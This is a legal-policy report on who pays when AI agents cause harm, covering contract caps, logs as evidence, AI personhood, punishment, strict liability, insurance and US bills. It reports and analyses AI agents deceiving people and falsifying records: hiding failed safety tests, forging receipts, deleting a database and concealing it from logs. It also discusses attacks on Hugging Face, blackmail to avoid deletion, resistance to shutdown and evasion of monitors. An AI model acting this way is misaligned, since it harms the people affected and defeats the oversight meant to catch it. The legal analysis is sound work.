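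Anysphere changed its terms between 29 April and 14 August, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks such documents, so different wording may have applied to PocketOS. But Schneider's *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025) reported that in June 2025 users already bore all the risks of using the AI's suggestions. Cursor's customers must also take disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of agreeing to the terms, according to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver*. If that requirement applied to PocketOS, a private arbitrator would decide its claim against Anysphere.

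The other suppliers have similar protections. Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits and data, and cap other liability at 12 months' fees. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups, although PocketOS may have been on a different plan. Many courts won't let a company use such clauses to escape liability for fraud or gross negligence, which could matter if a supplier had hidden what it knew about its agent.

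None of this would bind the burned customer, because she has no contract with either company. The two companies can't sign away her right to sue them. Under the EU directive, a company can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, even if that person signed it.

Even after she has been paid, contracts can determine who bears the cost. Suppose the equipment firm pays her the full $80,000 and asks the AI company for its $20,000 share. If the AI company's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, and the firm paid $6,000 last year, the AI company will argue that it owes at most $6,000.

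An indemnity could make the firm pay the whole loss. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's customers must cover claims that arise from their inputs or from use that breaks Anthropic's terms. If the AI company had a similar clause and prohibited the use of its model for gas safety, it could demand that the firm repay anything it had paid the burned customer, though that demand would be worthless if the firm were bankrupt. Anthropic also indemnifies its paying customers, but the clause that ConductAtlas quotes covers intellectual-property claims, not injuries.

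The car-rental businesses weren't parties to PocketOS's contracts with its suppliers, so those caps didn't bind them either. But they lost only time and bookings, so a negligence claim would face the same obstacle as the flour mill's. They would probably have to rely on their own contracts with PocketOS. PocketOS might then owe them more than it could recover from its suppliers.

### What logs can prove

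The PocketOS dispute shows why a court would need records from several companies. Railway's servers could show when the deletion command arrived and which token it carried, but might not show whether a person or an AI agent sent it, because Railway handled the request like one from any script. To find out who sent it, a court would need Cursor's record of the session, including the instructions, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. If complete, this record could also show whether a person had approved the command or allowed the tool to run code automatically, which affects whether Anysphere's disclaimer applies.

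Railway's records of how PocketOS created the token might show whether narrower options were available, but not whether a reasonable customer would have noticed them.

Crane treats the agent's explanation as a confession. When he asked why it had deleted the data, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." A court could check the agent's statements about events against the logs, but its statements about its reasons are much weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards even if something else produced the command. Anything the agent wrote before acting would be more useful, though still not proof of a motive. An employee's admission can often be used in court against the employer, but Anysphere and Anthropic could object that software is not an employee.

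Anyone who relies on a log in court must first show that it is genuine, for example with evidence of how the system creates and stores its records. This is harder if the agent could edit the log. Suppose the agent had told Crane that the database was intact and had removed the command from its session record. Railway's server records would still have shown the deletion, and comparing the two records would have exposed the lie. A host's records are therefore especially valuable in scheming cases, provided the agent had no access to them.

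To divide fault, a jury has to know both what happened and what each company could have prevented, and even a perfect activity log records only what happened. In the bakery case, the customer would need the AI company's test results and its staff's messages about them to show that the company bears a large share of the fault.

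## Could the AI system itself be sued or punished?

The customer burned in the oven fire can sue the equipment firm and the AI company, but not the oven agent that recorded the false pass, because an AI agent isn't a legal person. A legislature could change this, because legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that the law grants, and having a mind has never been a requirement. A company, for example, can own property, sign contracts and owe damages, although few people think companies are conscious.

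Courts can also treat a ship as a defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that maritime law developed this practice because a ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody appears to defend it, sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor.

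None of these has all the rights of a human being. A company can't vote, for example, and a river can't marry. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum wrote in 1992 that the question of personhood comes down to whether the law can and should give something a particular set of rights and duties (quoted in O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025).

### Electronic persons

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. He considered the objection that an AI that mismanaged the property would have no assets to compensate the beneficiaries, and answered that the AI could carry insurance.

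In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The request wasn't binding, and the Commission never proposed such a law.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied the same year, in *Of, for, and by the People*, that people would use electronic persons to escape their own liability. Suppose the software firm registers its sales agent as an electronic person and gives it $10,000. The agent steals the bid, and the rival wins a $350,000 judgment against it but collects only $10,000. The firm keeps what it earned from renting out the agent. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay when the owners have abused its separate legal status, and courts would need a similar rule for electronic persons.

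A law could avoid this by making the agent liable without releasing anyone else from liability. But suing the agent would help the rival only if the agent had money that the companies didn't. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, stating in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue in tort. These future systems would match or outperform humans at most work and pursue their own goals over long periods. Under current law such a system would be its developer's property. If its goals differed from the developer's, the developer would want to retrain it or switch it off, and the system would have a reason to resist.

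Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which "attack" covers everything from a shutdown to a war. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had been peaceful.

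Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down isn't credible, since humans could break it once they had a better model. But trade leaves both sides better off. For example, humans might provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. If either side attacked, it would lose future deals.

In the table, trade worth more than 2,000 to each side would make peace more valuable than a surprise attack. But mutual attack would also remain stable, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if each side believes the other wants peace, which humans would find hard to believe of an AI system with a history of scheming.

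If an AI system could own property, courts could also take that property away. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests that a judge could cut off a lawbreaking AI's access to computing power. But it also warns that an AI could use its rights to accumulate wealth and power at everyone else's expense. An agent with a bank account could pay strangers to carry out parts of a plan, as in Krook's terrorism example.

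The threat of losing savings would also do little to deter many of today's agents, because an agent whose aim ends with its task has no use for savings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to pass a test.

### Agents with no traceable owner

Leibo and colleagues are more interested in AI systems that nobody controls. They imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers. It keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then it causes harm. If volunteers around the world wrote its code, the victim may have nobody to sue.

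Leibo and colleagues would treat the AI system like a ship. It would have a fixed legal address, through official registration or a cryptographic identity, and a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software without deciding whether it was conscious. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an AI could face sanctions without having the right to vote.

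A ship eventually has to enter a harbour, where a court can have it seized, but an AI agent could copy itself to servers in several countries and move its cryptocurrency before a court had heard the case. Registering agents would help when their makers cooperate, but those makers are usually easy to find anyway.

A court also may not need an AI system to be a legal person in order to seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues say that lawsuits against things concern the relations between humans and the thing. American prosecutors already sue property they want to confiscate, as in *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins* (2008), and this does not imply that the property has rights and duties. A law could let victims claim an abandoned AI agent's money in the same way.

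### Duties without rights

Seizing an agent's money doesn't settle whether the agent did anything wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. The law would treat an agent's acts as the agent's own and judge whether the agent had breached its duties. The law already does roughly the reverse for small children, who have many rights and few duties.

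Their reason is that AI agents, unlike ordinary tools, can reason about the law and change their behavior. We blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife. But they think that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

Even if an AI agent had legal duties, the victim couldn't collect anything from it. The duties would help because developers and users would have to ensure that their agents followed the law. Such duties would also help the office-supply company's rival, because the agent could then commit a tort for which the company was vicariously liable.

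A court could get a similar result by asking whether a human who had done the same thing would have broken the law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) predicts that this comparison will become harder to make as agents do things no human can, such as talking to hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memories. It also can't cover a law written only for AI, such as a ban on agents copying themselves. But it works well for the stolen bid, because a salesman could have done everything the sales agent did.

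A bigger difficulty is that giving an agent a duty doesn't make it obey. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that AI agents won't follow the law by default. The proposal depends on developers building agents that follow the law even when breaking it would complete the task, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Some agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. A scheming agent might follow the law only when it detects a test.

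They also acknowledge the disturbing precedent of American slavery law, which imposed duties on enslaved people but gave them no rights. They reject it as a model for anything, and leave open whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection. If AI systems have such interests, permanently giving them duties without rights would be hard to defend.

### Which AI is the defendant, and what could it pay with?

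All these proposals need a defendant that a court can identify. In the Hugging Face attack there are at least three candidates:

- *The weights.* OpenAI has already deactivated the research prototype that did most of the work, and punishing GPT-5.6 Sol for its small part could take a product away from customers who had done nothing wrong.
- *A running copy.* An individual agent usually stops when its task ends, so it would probably no longer exist by the time of the trial.
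- *The group.* A court would have to decide whether it included agents that only exchanged messages with the attackers.

O'Keefe notes that the law may need new rules for deciding when several copies of a model count as one actor. Leibo and colleagues would assign personhood to lasting agents that keep their own memories, rather than to the underlying models. This approach would fit a bookkeeping agent that had worked for the bakery for three years, but a judgment against that agent would not change the thousands of other agents that share its weights.

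The agent could pay damages from money that a company had set aside, from insurance, or from its own earnings. In the first two cases people supply the money, and a law could instead require them to pay the victim directly or to insure themselves. Only the agent's own earnings would add a new source of compensation, and the agent may have already spent them, for example on servers, by the time a victim sues.

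### Fines, retraining and deletion

Swiss police once took a computer program into custody, as Abbott and Sarch recount in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An art project had given the program, Random Darknet Shopper, $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, and it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities later returned the program and everything else except the Ecstasy to its creators.

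Abbott and Sarch ask whether a court should be able to convict an AI system that does something criminal when no identifiable human is guilty. Punishment would have to bring enough benefits, respect limits such as the rule against punishing the innocent, and work better than the alternatives.

The first possible benefit is deterrence. Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing one AI system won't make other current systems behave better. The threat of deletion might even make some behave worse, as the blackmail in Anthropic's simulation suggests. Abbott and Sarch expect punishment to deter people instead. A developer that could lose a valuable system would have more reason to make it safe.

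Fining the developer would be a more accurate penalty than deleting the model. A court can match a fine to the harm, but a model's value does not depend on the harm it caused. Deleting a leading model over a $4,000 forgery would be far too harsh, while deleting one cheap copy after a fatal fire would deter nobody. A fine on the AI system itself would work only if the system owned money and needed it. If it owned none, somebody else would have to pay.

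Retribution means giving wrongdoers what they deserve, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can deserve anything. Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems have no feelings or interests. On that assumption, punishing them isn't unfair to them, but it also isn't real punishment by Sparrow's standard. Christina Mulligan, whom Abbott and Sarch cite, argues that revenge on a robot may still satisfy its victims. Abbott and Sarch answer that a popular punishment isn't necessarily just. They also worry that convicting an AI would suggest that it is responsible in the way a human is, and perhaps entitled to rights.

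The requirement of a mental element, such as intent, is another obstacle. A court could attribute a developer's or user's intent to the AI, as courts attribute an employee's intent to a company, but not in the cases Abbott and Sarch focus on, where no human had the intent. Legislators could instead create crimes for AI systems that require no mental element. Convicting people who are not at fault is usually unjust, but Abbott and Sarch think this objection is much weaker for a machine with no interests.

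Prevention is a better reason to act against the system. Retraining can remove a dangerous tendency from every copy a company runs, although it may also teach the model to hide the behaviour. Deletion is more certain, unless somebody else has a copy. But a court should be careful not to order either too soon, because victims may need the original model for reruns like the ones Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

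A regulator can have an AI system deleted without putting the system on trial. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission issued an order against Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, requiring it to delete facial-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI systems is coherent in theory but not justified. They think modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

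### State laws against AI personhood

Four American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. In 2022, Idaho passed the first of these laws, which also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*). North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023), and Utah's followed in 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). AI Frontiers lists Tennessee's law among the four in force by 1 September.

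Legislators in eight other states have considered such bills. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The state still had no such law in September. Missouri had no such law either, though its House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would also stop AI systems from marrying.

*Ohio House Bill 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and deny them any form of personhood. Trau (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that lawmakers were unlikely to act before their December deadline. If they don't, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill next year.

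Sponsors of these bills have cited religious belief, child safety and the fear that companies will use AI systems as scapegoats, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. The last reason resembles Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's objection. But AI systems had no legal personhood to begin with, so the laws mainly stop judges from recognising it later. They don't make any company pay, so in a state with a ban, the burned customer would still have to prove that the oven agent was defective or that somebody had been careless.

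The laws would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal, since an AI that can't be a legal person can't own property. They might still allow AI systems to have legal duties without personhood, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also prevent AI systems from being held responsible for harm.

None of the four laws settles whether software can run a company. Abbott and Sarch cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that American law already allows some companies to exist without human members. Such a company could own property and appear in court even if the software running it could not.

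AI Frontiers argues that today's language models probably shouldn't have legal personhood, but that a permanent ban is premature because nobody knows what future agents will be like. A legislature can't settle by vote whether an AI system is conscious, but it can repeal a ban, even if that may be politically difficult.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) opposes personhood for AI and favors treating AI systems as tools. It suggests that courts that see them as more independent than tools could look to cases about animals.

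Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain have developed a comparison between AI systems and animals that draws on medieval English law. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how they sort AI systems by the danger the systems pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
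|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

AI systems can be compared to animals, which differ in how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them. Some systems are like Pomeranians, whose owners correct their mistakes and compensate anyone they harm. For example, New York City's MyCity chatbot told businesses that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled, and the city remained responsible for that advice. Other systems are like pit bulls, which need stricter rules but still have owners whom a victim can sue. Others are like wild animals, which have no owner; society largely tolerates foxes, while medieval communities killed wolves. Even in these cases, someone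 who deliberately releases a malicious model could be liable.

Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf problem, but the agents were more like escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI had trained them and was running them. If owners stopped being liable for AI systems once they lost control of them, the most careless owners would be the hardest to sue.

Scheming also makes it harder to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are, because the danger may be hidden. The bakery's owner would have thought her bookkeeping agent was harmless until the mill asked for its money.

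Some premodern courts put animals on trial, a practice that O'Keefe and colleagues say now mystifies people. But nobody had to convict a wolf before hunting it. Officials could likewise shut down a dangerous AI agent that had no owner, and use its money to compensate its victims, without deciding whether it was guilty.

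## Which liability rule would best prevent harm and compensate victims?

Suppose the equipment firm that sold the bakery its oven agent also rents out AI agents that run gas boilers in apartment buildings. Like the oven agent, the boiler agent sometimes hides a failed safety test. On rare occasions this causes an explosion that does $30 million of harm to the tenants. The firm could fit only a cut-off valve, or it could fit the valve and also pay someone to inspect the boiler every week. All the numbers are invented.

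| Precaution | Yearly cost per building | Yearly chance of an explosion | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 30,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Valve | $200 | 1 in 100,000 | $300 | $500 |
| Valve and inspections | $600 | 1 in 300,000 | $100 | $700 |

The valve alone is the best choice overall, because it has the lowest total in the last column.

### Care and the amount of risky activity

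Under a negligence rule, a court applying Learned Hand's test would expect the firm to fit the valve but not to pay for inspections, which cost another $400 and prevent only $200 of harm. The firm fits the valve for $200 because it would otherwise expect to pay $1,000 in damages. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm whether or not it was careful, so it also chooses the valve, which gives the lowest total of safety spending and expected damages.

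Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care, which leaves $300 of expected harm. But if a building explodes despite the valve, its tenants get nothing under negligence and full compensation under strict liability.

The liability rule also affects how many buildings the firm serves. Suppose that, before safety costs and damages, the firm earns $900 a year from a large building and $350 from a small one. Under negligence, it earns $150 from a small building after paying for the valve, so it serves small buildings even though the $350 gain from each is less than the $500 total cost. Under strict liability, it would lose $150 on each small building and would serve only the large ones.

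Strict liability also gives firms a reason to invent better precautions. Suppose research could produce a $50 sensor that cuts the remaining harm from $300 to $100. No court could call a firm careless for lacking a device that did not exist, so under a negligence rule the firm has little reason to pay for the research. Under strict liability, the sensor would save the firm $150 per building after its price is subtracted.

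Scheming strengthens the case for strict liability, because an agent that falsifies its records may destroy the evidence of who was careless. Yao would usually divide responsibility by studying the log, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when that evidence is unavailable.

### When the company can't pay

Now suppose the firm has only $3 million available for victims. It may own more, but *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* notes that tort victims are generally unsecured creditors, so lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first. An explosion can then cost the firm at most a tenth of the harm. Its expected damages without the valve fall from $1,000 per building to $100, so the $200 valve is no longer worth buying under either rule. Small buildings also become profitable again. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay what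 a court would award. The prospect of damages does little to deter such a firm.

Strict liability can even produce less care than negligence. If the firm has $7 million, going without the valve costs it about $233 per building in expected damages. Under negligence, the firm buys the valve because it then spends $200 and owes nothing. Under strict liability, it would spend $200 on the valve and still face $70 in expected damages, for a total of $270, so it goes without the valve.

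Strict liability is therefore the better rule for companies that can pay damages, but for those that can't, it needs to be combined with compulsory insurance or a minimum asset requirement.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many startups could not. Trout thought that OpenAI's and Anthropic's survival would depend on whether investors gave them more money. Anthropic has since gone public, which should make raising money easier. For the largest developers, Trout considered the race for market share and overconfident founders bigger problems than inability to pay.

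### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Some harms would bankrupt any company that had to pay for them, and the worst might leave no working courts. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes two changes to address these problems.

The first is strict liability for developing advanced AI. American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. A court might accept that training a powerful model whose behaviour nobody can reliably control meets these conditions. The doctrine would fit the tenants' case better than the flour mill's, because the mill's loss was purely financial.

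Weil's second change is to award punitive damages after a small disaster that could easily have been a huge one. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining and hides this from the staff and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each and $10 million in total.

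Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Nobody could collect $1 trillion after the catastrophe, so Weil would charge the company the $2 billion now, by awarding each participant $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

Suppose the company could have removed the danger by delaying release for six months, at a cost of $500 million. It would release the system at once if it expected to pay only the $10 million, but would wait if it expected to pay $2.01 billion.

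In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's punitive award:

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)*

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could pay for, here $2 billion. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's own compensation, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total expected harm that the company could pay for. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how far precautions against the victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of *E<sub>P</sub>* across all the injuries. *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

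Suppose the system's deception injured 50 of the participants and a simple dosage error injured the other 50. If *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1 for deception and 0.2 for the error, the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33.3 million and each of the others about $6.7 million, although their injuries were equally bad. The company would save more by removing the system's tendency to deceive than by fixing the dosage error.

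The charge is too low if the small disaster might never happen. If the company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit like this, a $2.01 billion award costs it about $201 million on average, and it will release the system rather than spend $500 million on a delay. To charge the company in full, a court would have to award about $20 billion, which many companies couldn't pay. Weil's formula uses expected harm, which would produce the larger award, but he also suggests measuring expected harm by the harm the system actually did, which would produce the smaller one.

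### Objections to Weil's proposal

Awards could be very unpredictable. If one jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% and another at 2%, the first awards $200 million and the second $20 billion for the same conduct. Weil suggests that experts use tests to estimate the probability that a model could cause a particular catastrophe and the probability that it would if it could. Multiplying probabilities of 10% and 2% would give the 0.2% in his example. But a scheming model might behave well during the tests, which would make the estimate too low.

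Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a regulator has to make it before anyone has seen the system fail. Seeing the failure helps a jury less than this suggests, because Weil also says the jury must judge the risk by what the company knew or should have known when it released the system. The failure can therefore help experts decide what to investigate, but it can't itself raise the estimate. A regulator could at least apply the same estimate to everyone.

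Existing law is another obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which Weil accepts is hard to prove in most AI cases. A legislature could remove that requirement, but it would have more trouble with the size of the awards. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in Weil's example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted dishonestly, whereas Weil wants to impose punitive damages on companies that were only careless, and even on some that took proper care.

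Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom Weil was replying to, worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Suppose the agent in the boiler example saves the tenants of a small building $200 a year in heating that the firm can't charge for. The agent then produces $550 of benefits for $500 of costs, but under strict liability the firm still loses $150 and withdraws it. Weil would have the government subsidise such benefits instead of letting companies impose risks on other people for free. A subsidy of just over $150 would keep the agent in the building, if the government could identify which services deserve one.

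The most serious objection in the case of scheming systems is that small disasters may not precede large ones. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his scheme wouldn't work very well if companies expected few small disasters. The system in the clinical trial revealed itself because it had a modest aim. A system that behaved well until it could do something much worse would give juries no earlier case on which to base the charge.

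### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. An insurer covering the full $30 million for the boilers would charge about $1,000 per building without the valve and $300 with it, plus its own costs. Even a firm with only $3 million would then fit the valve and avoid the small buildings. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower's finding that environmental incidents fell after Texas tightened a similar requirement for oil and gas producers.

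This works only if the insurer can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, and finding out whether a model hides things is much harder than inspecting a valve. Insurance can also make a firm less careful because the insurer pays for accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers respond by monitoring their customers, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover the worst risks.

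In late 2025, Trout thought that existing policies probably covered most small AI accidents, but insurers were beginning to write exclusions for AI. The largest risks were mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for each claim. For example, if the limit is $5 million and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

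Trout proposes requiring only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. The requirement would encourage them to form a shared insurer. They couldn't each set up their own, because a company that insures itself hasn't passed the risk to anyone else with a reason to check its work. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

### The nuclear precedent

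Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private investment by capping what a plant's owner could owe after an accident. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulates American reactors.) Compensation comes from two layers:

- The plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance.
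- If the harm exceeds this, the owners of all large commercial reactors contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

With 95 reactors, the second layer provides about $15 billion. Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap. No accident had exhausted the first layer by 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018). In 2024 Congress extended the law to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

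The second layer gives reactor owners a financial interest in one another's safety. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, proposes "shared residual liability" for leading AI firms, which would have a similar effect. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. If ten of them each contributed $158 million, they would raise only $1.58 billion.

Weil rejects the nuclear law as a model because its cap leaves the public to bear the worst losses. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but that nobody yet knows how to do this for an AI system of unlimited capability. The boiler example supports him, because a law that capped liability at $3 million would give a wealthy firm the same reason to leave out the valve as a firm with only $3 million.

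A liability cap with guaranteed insurance is still useful if the main aim is to make sure victims receive something. To prevent catastrophes as well, it would need safety rules to replace the incentive the cap removes.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Some lawmakers would reduce developers' liability instead. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil claims over errors its AI makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an accountant, is using it to serve a client. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would require the developer to publish details of the model's testing, its risks and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and to tell professionals about known failures. It would not protect a developer that had been reckless. Lummis's office denies in *Lummis Introduces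 AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that this is blanket immunity.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent had forged the receipt while a licensed accountant was using it for the bakery. The bill's definition of an error includes "deceptive" output. If the AI company had disclosed the forgeries in its tests, the mill couldn't sue the company for negligence unless a court found the release reckless. The mill could still sue the accountant.

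This arrangement is sensible when a professional can check the work, as a lawyer can look up a case that an AI system cites. It works badly for scheming, because the agent hides what the professional needs to check. The bill gives developers a good reason to disclose scheming, but it weakens their reason to fix it afterwards. It wouldn't protect the developers of the oven agent or the sales agent, or protect OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face attack, because no licensed professional was using those systems to serve a client.

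### What the bills in Congress would do

| Bill | Main effect | Would it give victims a new claim? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Makes developers liable for carelessness and defects | Yes, for individuals |
| RISE Act | Protects developers from some claims | No, it would remove some |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lets the government order shutdowns | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Sets standards for controlling AI agents | No |
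| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and allows suspensions | No |

Of these bills, only the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would create liability to victims. An individual could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise or a defective product. The customer burned by the oven would no longer have to argue that software is a product. If the AI company were insolvent, she could make the equipment firm pay instead. The bill would also bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, so the AI company might not be able to cap what it owes the firm at one year's fees.

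The bill's strict liability is narrower than the kind in the boiler example. Under the bill, a victim who blames the design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, so the tenants would probably lose if the firm had fitted the valve and nobody knew of anything better. The bill's headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue contains only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so Hugging Face and the office-supply company's rival probably couldn't sue under it.

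The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to shut down a system after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. These incidents include a system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, which is close to the definition of scheming. But the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the July attack, even though Hugging Face had no part in the test. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done.

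The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would have a federal agency write standards for identifying, monitoring and controlling AI agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would cover tamper-proof logs and be voluntary for most organisations. Victims could still cite them as evidence of carelessness, as they can cite existing guidance from US cybersecurity agencies.

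On 3 August, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) from Steptoe, an American law firm, listed the other four bills as introduced but not passed. None of the five appears to have become law by early December. The AI LEAD Act gained two more sponsors in March, according to PolicyRisk, but Axios reported in September that AI bills in general had made little progress.

### Federal pre-emption and the case for existing law

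Congress can also pre-empt, or override, state law, which would give companies one set of rules instead of 50. Most American tort law is state law, so if Congress overrode state tort claims without creating federal ones, the burned customer could have nobody to sue.

Federal proposals differ in how much state law they would override. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, objected that the draft's federal rules didn't justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of one part of that draft, is narrower. According to Steptoe's summary, it would stop states from imposing new transparency duties on developers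 concerning catastrophic risks, which doesn't seem to bar ordinary injury claims. The AI LEAD Act would expressly let states keep stronger protections.

Congress could also leave the matter to the courts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) supports part of the case for this by noting that tort law has adapted before. In the mid-twentieth century, when victims struggled to prove that manufacturers had been careless, American law developed strict liability for defective products. Claims about design and warnings have since moved back towards negligence, but the article argues that truly strict liability remains a workable option for AI.

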